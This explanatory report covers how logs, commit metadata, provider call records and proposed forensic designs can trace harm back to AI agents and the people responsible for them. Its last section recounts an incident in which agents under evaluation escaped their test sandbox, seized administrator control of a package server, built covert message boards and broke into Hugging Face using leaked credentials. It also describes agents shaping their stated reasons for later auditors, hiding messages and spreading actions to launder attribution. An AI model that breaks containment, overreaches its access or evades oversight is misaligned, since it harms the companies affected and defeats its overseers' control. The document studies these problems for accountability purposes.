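# Action logs, commit tags and audit trails as evidence for tracing harm to AI agents

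## The records agents leave and the links an investigator must prove

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task, executes the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, so the model acts on real systems. Companies let agents edit code, query and change databases, send messages and make payments, often over many steps that nobody watches individually.

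*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. What happened, whether the agent followed policy, and who or what was responsible are separate questions, and Nian and colleagues think nobody can answer them with confidence for most agents now in use. Investigators depend unusually heavily on records because a model's explanation of its conduct is new text, generated on request, and is not guaranteed to match what drove the action.

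### From the harm back to a person

To trace harm back to an AI agent and the people responsible for it, an investigator must prove several links. If data is missing, the investigator has to show that a command deleted it, rather than a failing disk, and that the command came from an agent session (one run of one agent), rather than a colleague at a keyboard. The next links are which model wrote the command, which account the model calls ran under, which person or company (the operator) holds that account, and who told the agent to do what. Each link needs its own proof, because evidence for one rarely helps with the next. For example, a database log can prove which command emptied a table without showing whether a person or an agent was using the login.

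Some writers use a shorter chain. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with fraud, civil wrongs and breach of contract, asks for two links that others can verify independently, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal person. It also warns that a specific legal person at the end of the trail may be a straw man and not the party actually responsible, which applies to the longer chain too.

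The chain can also break in the middle while both ends look sound. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do) to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that B picked the skill during the run, so an investigator who stops at the visible caller blames the wrong component.

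### What each record contains

The fullest record of a run is the session log, or transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's output, every tool call with its result, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The harness, the code that runs between model calls, writes this log. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the transcript is a plaintext file on the user's own machine. It is kept for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, but the user can change that period. An investigator who arrives later may find no transcript, and someone with access to the machine could have edited the file before it was deleted.

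Even an intact transcript can lack information an investigator needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent transcripts through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so an investigator often couldn't tell from them whether a person had agreed to a step, or match the steps to entries in other logs by time.

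Shah and Kathrotia also separate the session history, which is the full transcript, from the working context, which is the text the model receives at a given step. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces older turns with a summary, and in one test suite they cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. So finding "leave the live database alone" at the top of a transcript does not prove that the model still had that instruction in its context when it acted. The model may also misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia want harness code to write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify.

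A tool-call record is narrower, covering one request by the model to use a tool, such as running a command or querying a database, and the outcome. Claude Code can export these records to a company's own log store. According to Anthropic's documentation, each record includes a session ID, the ID of the prompt that triggered the call, the tool's name, an ID for the call itself, a timestamp, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and whether permission came from a standing configuration or from the user. A companion event for each model request adds the model's name and a request ID. The company has to switch the export on, and by default it omits the text of prompts and the arguments passed to tools. The record then shows when a shell command ran but not which command it was. Nian and colleagues would call that action covered but not recoverable; their example is a database call recorded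 without its query or the data it returned. A further setting adds the arguments but truncates any value longer than 512 characters.

In team chat channels, Claude works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who gave it the task.

The systems an agent acts on keep system and network logs. A database server can log the statement, the login and the time, and a web server logs requests and the addresses they came from. One advantage of these logs is that the agent's operator often plays no part in keeping them, at least when the harm falls on an outsider. But a login name may not show which agent acted. A 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine points out that agents often work through shared service accounts or borrowed user tokens, which makes attribution difficult. A more basic limit is that the logs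 may not show what caused the agent to act. *HANSARD*, a proposed design for forensic records (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), explains that established forensic tools trace causes through operating-system events, while much of what influences an agent is ordinary language. If a sentence on a web page led the agent to delete a file, the machine may log a download and a deletion, with nothing to connect them.

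Code changes leave a record in commit metadata. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a message, all written by the developer's tools. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits from its cloud coding agent, Copilot, list Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author, and a line in the commit message links permanently to the session log. GitHub's documentation adds that the commits are signed. Each commit therefore ties the action to a session and a named human. That person started the task but may not have reviewed or merged the change, and an action that never ends in a commit leaves no such link.

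Banks, card networks and payment processors record the payer, payee, amount, time and means of authorisation for each payment. An ordinary payment record does not show whether a person or a program started the payment, and it contains none of the prompt. It is useful at the end of the chain because it can lead to an account holder with a legal name.

The last record is the call log kept by the provider, the company that hosts the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) models this log as a list of calls, each with its input, output, timestamp, session identifier and customer account. The provider does not observe the agent's tools, the machine it runs on or its external actions. If the model writes a command to delete a table, the provider has the text of the command. It learns the result only if the operator's software sends it back in a later call, and then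 only as that software reports it.

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps this log for some limited time. Whether it does depends on the contract:

- OpenAI's developer documentation gives up to 30 days by default for its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses. Approved customers can have that content left out.
- Anthropic's own pages do not quite agree. Anthropic's *API and data retention* has the company keeping no conversation content by default, except for certain models, among them Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that require 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* has it deleting the inputs and outputs of its programming interface within 30 days. Content that its safety systems flag can stay for up to two years.
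- Under a zero-data-retention agreement the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed the request, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) puts the promise. Anthropic offers similar agreements, but still reserves the right to keep flagged content.

The two companies have diverged on data retention for their strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to serve such models to businesses without retaining their data, while Anthropic had made 30 days of retention a condition. This matters to investigators because victims can be slow to find out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and that the agency, Services Australia, received notice 84 days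 later, on 10 September. If a customer's agent had done the same under a 30-day limit, and no safety system had flagged the session, the provider would have deleted the record of the calls before the victim knew about the access.

### The observability gap

The main difficulty in linking the system log to the provider's call log is what Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. The victim, or an authority acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can observe the agent's behaviour but not the model calls behind it or the account that made them. The provider can see the calls and the accounts, but not the agent's outside interactions that led to those calls. Neither can connect the agent to an account from its own observations alone. The provider may hold the decisive entry but have no efficient way to find it among the many sessions running at the same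 moment.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion and began to reconstruct it, but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases of this kind by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process, and that human attackers pose the same problem. Their concern is that this approach doesn't scale, because each incident takes a separate investigation across several organisations while agents produce incidents at machine speed. They propose that the authority plant distinctive content where the agent will read it and that the provider search its logs for that content. This remedy, like the call log itself, works only if a provider hosts the model, because an operator who runs it on private hardware leaves no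 provider's log.

The gap is also much narrower when the operator and the victim are the same company, because that company holds both the database log and the transcript and can ask its provider about its own account.

### Occurrence, cause and answerability

An investigator can draw different kinds of conclusion from a complete chain of records. Sardianos and colleagues separate reconstruction (what occurred), causal attribution (what caused it) and accountability (who is answerable), and argue that current practice conflates them although each has its own standard of evidence. They turn this distinction into tiers.

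| Tier | Evidence | What it may support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A narrative drawn from correlations in the log | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one independent recorder, with proof that nobody altered it or left entries out | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays of the run in which the investigator suppresses an event and checks whether the harm still follows | A claim about cause |
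| E3 | E2, plus agreement from independent recorders that different organisations control | Naming a responsible party |

HANSARD exists only as a design, and it sets a very high standard of evidence. It would rate a plaintext transcript on an engineer's laptop E0 however damning the content, although most people who read an explicit deletion command in it would draw a conclusion and probably be right. The standard is strict because it assumes that the parties under suspicion produce the record and may have shaped it. That assumption seems about right for a dispute between companies, but looks excessive for a company investigating its own accident.

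Accountability does not follow from the other two. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers a case in which the act is known but it is still unclear who should answer for it: the agent that carried out the request, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, or the provider whose training left the model open to manipulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers can exploit this spread of responsibility by designing an attack in which no single link looks responsible.

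### A customer table deleted at 14:03

Suppose an online shop finds its customer table missing. Two engineers, a nightly script and a coding agent all use the same database login, `reports`. The engineers start the agent from a shared user account on an office server, and the shop exports tool-call records with the default settings.

| Link | What the investigator finds | State |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to action | The database log has a command at 14:03:12, under `reports`, that drops the table | Settled |
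| Action to session | The tool-call record has a two-second shell command that ended at 14:03:13, without its text; the transcript has the full command and the database's reply | Settled by the transcript |
| Session to model | The record of the model request has the model's name and a request ID | Settled |
| Model to account | The provider matches the request ID to the shop's account | Settled while the provider keeps the entry |
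| Account to operator | The contract and the invoices name the shop | Settled |
| Operator to instruction | The transcript opens with a request to remove unused tables from the test copy; either engineer could have typed it | Open |

If the shop had looked after the 30 days were up, it would no longer have had the transcript, and only the closely matching times would have linked the action to the session. That would be weak evidence, because the script or an engineer could have used the same login at the same time.

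The cause is also unknown. The request concerned the test copy, but the agent deleted the live table. A configuration file may have pointed the test name at the live server, or a summary may have dropped the words "test copy" partway through the run. The transcript shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. To find that out, someone would have to rerun the session with the file corrected or the words restored. Whatever the rerun showed, the shop would still have to decide whether to hold responsible the engineer who typed the request or whoever gave the agent a login that could drop tables.

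If the agent instead belongs to a stranger who stole the login, the shop has its database log and an unfamiliar network address. The stranger's provider has records identifying the model and account, along with the text of the command, but these are in one session among many, and the provider has no reason to know that a table has disappeared. The transcript that would link the two sets of records is on the stranger's machine.

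## What makes an agent's actions attributable in principle

How far the shop's investigator can trace the missing customer table depends mostly on what the agent's software recorded before anything went wrong. Nian and colleagues try to define what such software has to record. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for any violation. They call it auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do both.

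### Five conditions for a verdict

The definition starts from the finding an auditor must deliver, which Nian and colleagues write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the verdict under a stated policy ("comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions.

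Action recoverability supplies s. The record has to include the actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs, in enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure this by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields preserved for the recorded actions. The shop's default export of tool-call records would have high coverage but low fidelity.

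Lifecycle coverage supplies c. A run has phases, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs, and a list of completed actions can leave them out. Suppose a policy check blocked the office agent's first email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. A log with only the database query and the sent email would not show whether the agent had complied with the policy from the start or found a way around it. The measures are the share of phases that the record covers and the total length of the phases it misses. Both are necessary because a log that misses one phase in ten covers 90% of phases whether the missing one lasted one step or a thousand.

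Policy checkability supplies ν. Nian and colleagues limit it to rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". For each rule, the record supports a result of comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the system logged. A company whose logs have no approval field, for example, cannot tell from them whether its agent followed an approval rule. The framework excludes rules that need interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

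Responsibility attribution provides r, the chain from whatever executed the action back to the person who started the task. Its score is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered from the record. When several agents jointly produced an outcome, the auditor has to recover a network of influences instead.

Evidence integrity supplies σ. It ranges from logs that anyone can edit unnoticed, through append-only logs and hash-chained logs (in which changing one entry breaks the links after it), to signed entries that an outsider can verify. The other four dimensions depend on this one.

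A system counts as auditable when its scores reach thresholds that the deployer chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds, and they argue only informally that five dimensions are enough.

### Detect, enforce, recover

Different parts of this evidence are available at different stages. Before deployment, an auditor can inspect code and settings, but there is no run to examine. While the agent runs, software can stop an action or write a protected record of it. Afterwards, an investigator has only the evidence that survived. Nian and colleagues call the corresponding mechanisms detect, enforce and recover, and they give separate evidence for each.

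A detection scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, not missing logs, so they support the claim about auditability only indirectly. A project that doesn't check what its tools receive probably doesn't keep good records of it either.

The evidence for enforcement is stronger. A program called Aegis sits between the model's request and the tool, and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis also writes signed records that include the calls' full arguments. But it records only the immediate executor and the session,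 so the chain of responsibility is incomplete.

Recovery is for cases where the log has been lost. The method tested hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which lets an auditor with the right key identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (word fragments) correctly. When the experimenters removed every agent identifier, agent-level accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%. Other methods scored 0% to 4.2%. Neither result is accurate enough to justify accusing an operator. Recovery also cannot restore a field that nobody recorded, or prove that a log was intact before someone signed it.

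The same research group built all three tools and tested them separately. Nobody has yet produced the full five-part verdict for a single deployed system with a known violation.

### Assigning responsibility without a log

Nian and colleagues claim that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable. This is nearly true by definition, because their definition of accountability requires the auditor to reach a verdict from the record alone. If "accountable" has its ordinary meaning of having to answer for a harm, counterexamples are possible.

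One is strict liability, under which a party pays for a harm whether or not it was at fault. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that the claimant would only have to prove that a risk from the liable party's sphere materialised. If such a rule covered operators and a customer's agent wiped a supplier's database, the supplier could win without knowing what misled the agent. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal for American tort law, Yao (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence of the interaction is truly unavailable.

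Even under strict liability, the supplier still has to prove that an agent did the damage and that this customer operated it. Strict liability does not help the shop against the stranger who stole its login, because the shop cannot name the defendant. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that strict liability requires control over the AI, or the ability to control it, and that it is hard to determine which of the many actors who built a system had that control. An operator who has paid will probably try to recover the money from the provider of the model or of some component, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* points out that this second dispute can bring back the need to prove fault or a defect. Strict liability may therefore only postpone the need for logs.

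An operator's admission can also connect an agent to a person. Yao discusses a February 2026 incident in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The operator came forward, so no model provider had to help make the connection. But he had reportedly given the agent broad freedom and had not reviewed the post, so he could hardly say why the agent wrote it. The maintainer would need the prompts to check how much freedom the agent really had. Admissions can also be self-serving. A company may blame its agent for something an employee did, and only records would reveal this.

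Yao proposes that when records are missing or selectively kept, courts should be able to draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them. A company could then lose a case partly because it kept no logs. This approach, too, works only once the claimant has found the company.

The claim therefore seems too strong for attributing harm to a known operator, and about right for attributing it to anything inside the operator's system. Without records, a court can still decide who pays, but not which component failed or whether the agent broke a rule. A company needs to know both to prevent a repeat.

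### Records that the suspects produce

Nian and colleagues' integrity levels protect a log entry after it is written. Sardianos and colleagues, whose HANSARD design provided the previous section's tiers of evidence, object that the problem starts earlier, because the record is "produced by the suspects". The agents write the messages and the stated reasons, and the operator's software determines what is logged.

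Attribution has to withstand three kinds of adversary. The first is an outside attacker who plants instructions in content the agent will read. The second is an agent that acts as though someone will later reconstruct its run, and so gives innocent-looking reasons or exerts its influence through other agents. The third is a dishonest recorder who controls part of the logging and omits, reorders or invents entries. Signatures do little against the last two because they don't show whether an entry is true or whether others were left out.

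HANSARD moves the recording out of the agents' reach. It places programs called witnesses at five points an agent must pass through to act: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Witnesses are not agents, and the content they record cannot steer them. Each witness numbers its entries, so if entries 41 and 43 exist but 42 does not, the gap is evidence that something is missing. Ordinary tamper-evident logs prove only that nobody altered the entries they contain. HANSARD files an agent's account of its own reasoning as a document that itself needs explaining, never as proof of a cause.

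The deployer also signs a statement before the system starts, listing the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that do not. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. If the deployer did not set up sealed recording beforehand, every finding stays at the lowest tier, however diligent the investigation. The protection covers only channels with a witness. An agent that finds another way to act, or hides a message in harmless text, leaves no gap in the numbering.

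### The information that explains a failure

Even an accurate and complete record must be detailed enough to show why the agent acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes. The paper divides the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

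System factors are fixed before the agent gets its task. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the harness code described in the previous section. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent does under these conditions. Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

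The shop's accident could involve all three. A harness that dropped the words "test copy" from its summary would be a system factor. A configuration file that pointed to the live server would be a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to notice which server it had reached would be an error of observation. The categories sometimes overlap, but this matters little because their purpose is to help investigators form hypotheses and find repairs.

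Testing the hypotheses requires records that outsiders rarely get. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. From public information, they could conclude that the scaffolding did not filter the input or catch the output. They could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to determine that.

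They ask developers and deployers to keep the following and to make it available to investigators on request:

- Activity logs with the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. These include system and user prompts, outside content, reasoning traces, actions and scaffolding logs. Each entry needs a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component.
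- System documentation on architecture, training data and methods, components, evaluations and risk mitigation, plus a change log for every model version. To make a rerun possible, investigators also need the exact version and settings and, in severe cases, secure access to the scaffolding or the model itself.
- Tool information: what the agent did or tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, what instructions the agent had for using it, how the agent got access, and what user data the tool held for personalisation. The list also covers the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance) and any errors with their causes.

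Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, modeled on the current practice of 30 days, and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer periods where harm is more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases or give financial advice. They accept zero-retention agreements, which may prevent a full investigation, if providers restrict who qualifies.

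Such a long list raises privacy concerns. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller logs only to investigators. Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction, along with encryption, but admit that they have not established which methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

### When two causes each suffice

Good records give an investigator a list of candidate causes, and the investigator must then decide which of them brought about the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in Anglo-American law is the but-for test, under which an action caused the harm if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, gives the example of Ben, who runs a red light and hits Alice's car. If Ben had stopped, Alice would have crossed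 undamaged, so his running the light was a necessary cause. With an agent, an investigator can sometimes test such a counterfactual instead of just imagining it, by replaying the run with one event suppressed.

The but-for test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two agents send a command to delete the same table at the same instant. If either command had not been sent, the other would still have deleted the table, so the test implies that neither caused the deletion, even though nothing else did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the law instead holds both defendants liable when both are culpable and each did enough to cause the harm.

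If the commands arrive a second apart, the case becomes one of pre-emption, because the first command destroys the table and leaves nothing for the second to delete. Under the but-for test, the first agent is again not a cause, since the second would have done the same damage a moment later. The law nevertheless imposes liability for the act that took effect and not for the one it prevented. Who is liable can therefore depend on the order of two log entries, but many agent transcripts have no timestamps.

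Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could exploit this weakness deliberately, by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. They call this attribution laundering. Their answer is to measure causal contribution by degree. For any set of agents S, let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when replays suppress every member of S. They then compute

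ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents).

For the two simultaneous deletions, suppressing either agent changes nothing and suppressing both saves the table, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. If one agent instead had to find the password before the other could use it, suppressing either would prevent the harm, and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. A value near 1 therefore means that the agents caused the harm in combination and no single agent was decisive. HANSARD calculates responsibility shares with the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the group could form. These shares would not distinguish the two cases, because each agent gets one half in both.

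The replay can also handle a backup agent that stood ready to delete the table but never had to. It holds the backup at its recorded inaction while suppressing the first agent's action. The table then survives, so the first agent counts as a cause. This method fails when both agents acted simultaneously, because holding the second command as recorded means the table disappears whatever the first agent does. Only suppressing both commands reveals the agents' part in the deletion. When a search of this kind fails, HANSARD reports "no cause found" within a stated limit and never reports that an agent has been cleared.

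Nobody has tested any of this, and the values of ρ above come from invented cases with perfect replays. If a provider changes a commercial model without notice, replays may not reproduce the original behaviour, and the design would then allow no claim about cause. The index has not been calibrated, and a company that duplicates its agents for reliability would appear to be laundering. The cost at production scale is unknown.

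### A script with an author, an approver and an agent

Suppose a company has a script that empties every database on a list, which combines names stored in the script with names typed in the command. Ana wrote the script and mistakenly left the live customer database among the stored names. Bram reviewed the script, missed the error and gave the approval that the system requires before it runs any script. An agent instructed to clear the test database runs the script and types only the test database's name, but the script also empties the customer database.

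In a second version of the story, the agent makes its own mistake by typing the live database's name as well. The script merges the two lists and empties the live database once. The table shows what would have happened under different changes.

| Change | Agent types only the test name | Agent also types the live name |
|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves the live database out of the script | Data safe | Data lost |
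| The agent leaves the live database out of the command | Already the case | Data lost |
| Neither includes the live database | Data safe | Data safe |
| Bram refuses the script outright | Data safe | Data safe |
| Bram spots the error and Ana corrects it | Data safe | Data lost |
| The agent never runs the script | Data safe | Data safe |

When the agent types only the test name, Ana's error, Bram's approval and the agent's run all pass the but-for test. They are ordinary joint causes, for which the law commonly holds each culpable party liable for the whole harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The test does not rank the causes. Ana and Bram were careless, while the agent ran an approved script with the right name, and its only possible fault was not reading the script first.

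Ana might argue that Bram's later approval broke the causal chain between her error and the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the doctrine, a later human act breaks the chain only if it is voluntary and highly culpable, which usually means intentional but sometimes reckless. Mere negligence is not enough. A hurried review would therefore not break the chain, but approving the script after seeing the error might. An approval entry with Bram's name and the time would not show whether he had seen the error.

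When the agent also types the live name, neither mistake passes the test, because either one alone would have caused the harm. The agent's run still passes. Whether Bram's conduct passes depends on what we imagine he would have done instead. Refusing outright would have saved the data, but a careful review that led Ana to correct the script would not. The law is unsettled here too. Courts occasionally, and inconsistently, deny liability when the harm would have happened even without the careless part of the defendant's act.

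The agent cannot pay damages, so responsibility for its part in the loss has to pass to a person or a company. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law for a rule that would make those who design, deploy and supervise agents liable. Yao would use the log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an objective? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible change, without confirmation? In the second version, a person did set an objective, and emptying the live database was irreversible. Bram had approved the script but not this command. Yao's approach would then point to whoever built or deployed an agent that could take such a step without asking.

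The company can't apply any of this until it knows which version of the story happened. In both versions, the commit history would show Ana's error and the database log would show the same deletion. The versions differ by one name in the agent's command, which would be missing from a tool-call record that omits arguments.

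## The Hugging Face intrusion and the two investigations that met

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into production servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Nobody had told them to attack another company. For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately without knowing they were looking at the same agents. The records are unusually full because OpenAI both operated the agents and hosted the models, so it had the transcripts that an outside operator would have kept.

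### A log on someone else's machine

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits software that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine security alerts. The company then used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The first attempt failed because commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own servers. The company reports that within hours this analysis produced a timeline, mapped the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. It gives no error rate for the analysis.

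Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July. It gives times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the account's main figures: about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

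Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents staging the attack from a sandbox that they had taken over from a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The logs probably came from that same sandbox. If so, the 17,600 actions include preparation and side projects as well as the attack on Hugging Face. The dates fit this reading, since the timeline opens on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems.

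Much of Hugging Face's evidence therefore came from a machine that neither company owned. If the agents had worked only through services that kept no logs, Hugging Face would have had little evidence beyond its own server records.

Hugging Face judged from these records that the agents had acted on their own. Thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and the software behind them looked to Hugging Face like a harness for security research, which was close to the truth. Scale and speed alone could not rule out a person who launched the swarm and occasionally steered it, but OpenAI's records later supported Hugging Face's judgement.

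The records did not show whose agents they were. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the attacker had used, and that it could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The account names in its logs were misleading, because the agents had used credentials that real Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14 such credentials that one agent found on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Network addresses were not much more useful. On 10 July Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, but OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so its address would hardly have stood out. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named nobody behind the "AI agent framework".

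### Three alerts at OpenAI

Inside OpenAI, the agents ran in containers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on this server, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

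The first security alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a systematic check of which services on a network respond). Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. These findings provided most of the information needed for attribution. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, and it continued. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

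The second alert came on 5 July, after the volume of agent activity had made the server unavailable. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and configuration changes showing that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about it or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The agents had built a new board by the evening of 8 July.

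The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face's public disclosure and, as a customer, contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July the same kind of monitoring produced a third alert, about unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. Again, OpenAI linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI treats their actions there as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, this alert would not have occurred, and it is unclear what else would have led OpenAI to investigate.

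### The credentials that matched

While following up the third alert, OpenAI's responders identified an account where the agents had been storing files, on an outside storage platform that the report calls Organization 1. The files that the responders preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

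Hugging Face added two further matches. OpenAI's Artifactory hostname had turned up in its investigation, and so had the same Organization 1 account.

None of the three matches would have been conclusive alone. More than one attacker can find credentials leaked onto the public internet, and OpenAI says only that the credential match made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname could have meant that OpenAI was another victim, since an intruder's files often contain the names of other systems it has entered. The Organization 1 account belonged to an outside user whose credential had also leaked. Together, though, the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could check them against its own transcripts. It publicly disclosed its role the next day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes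 this as the part of the story that Hugging Face could not have supplied.

The matching credentials happened to close the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues propose to close with planted text, but not until a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The match also depended on OpenAI being the operator. If one of OpenAI's customers had run the agents on its own machines, OpenAI's internal network would not have raised an alert, and probably no one would have searched the storage account.

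### One login for many agents

After the company was identified, any of thousands of agents could still have been responsible. By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address, but sharing a credential makes attribution harder. As with the online shop's `reports` login, a record that identifies users by login would show one user however many agents were active. To identify the agent, an investigator would need another record, such as the agent's transcript or its container's network traffic.

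OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did little to make the agents on the second board easier to identify. Wijk and colleagues report that agents could post there with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. One agent noted that it could browse the server without logging in, which makes a visitor even harder to trace than a shared login does.

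The agents signed their posts with names that they chose themselves and the board did not check. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had posted under another's name by mistake and had set off an action it did not intend. Some agents then began to use cryptographic signatures. By the end of that day 19 had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages, out of roughly 63,000 text messages on the board. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but it did not tie the key to a particular run. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

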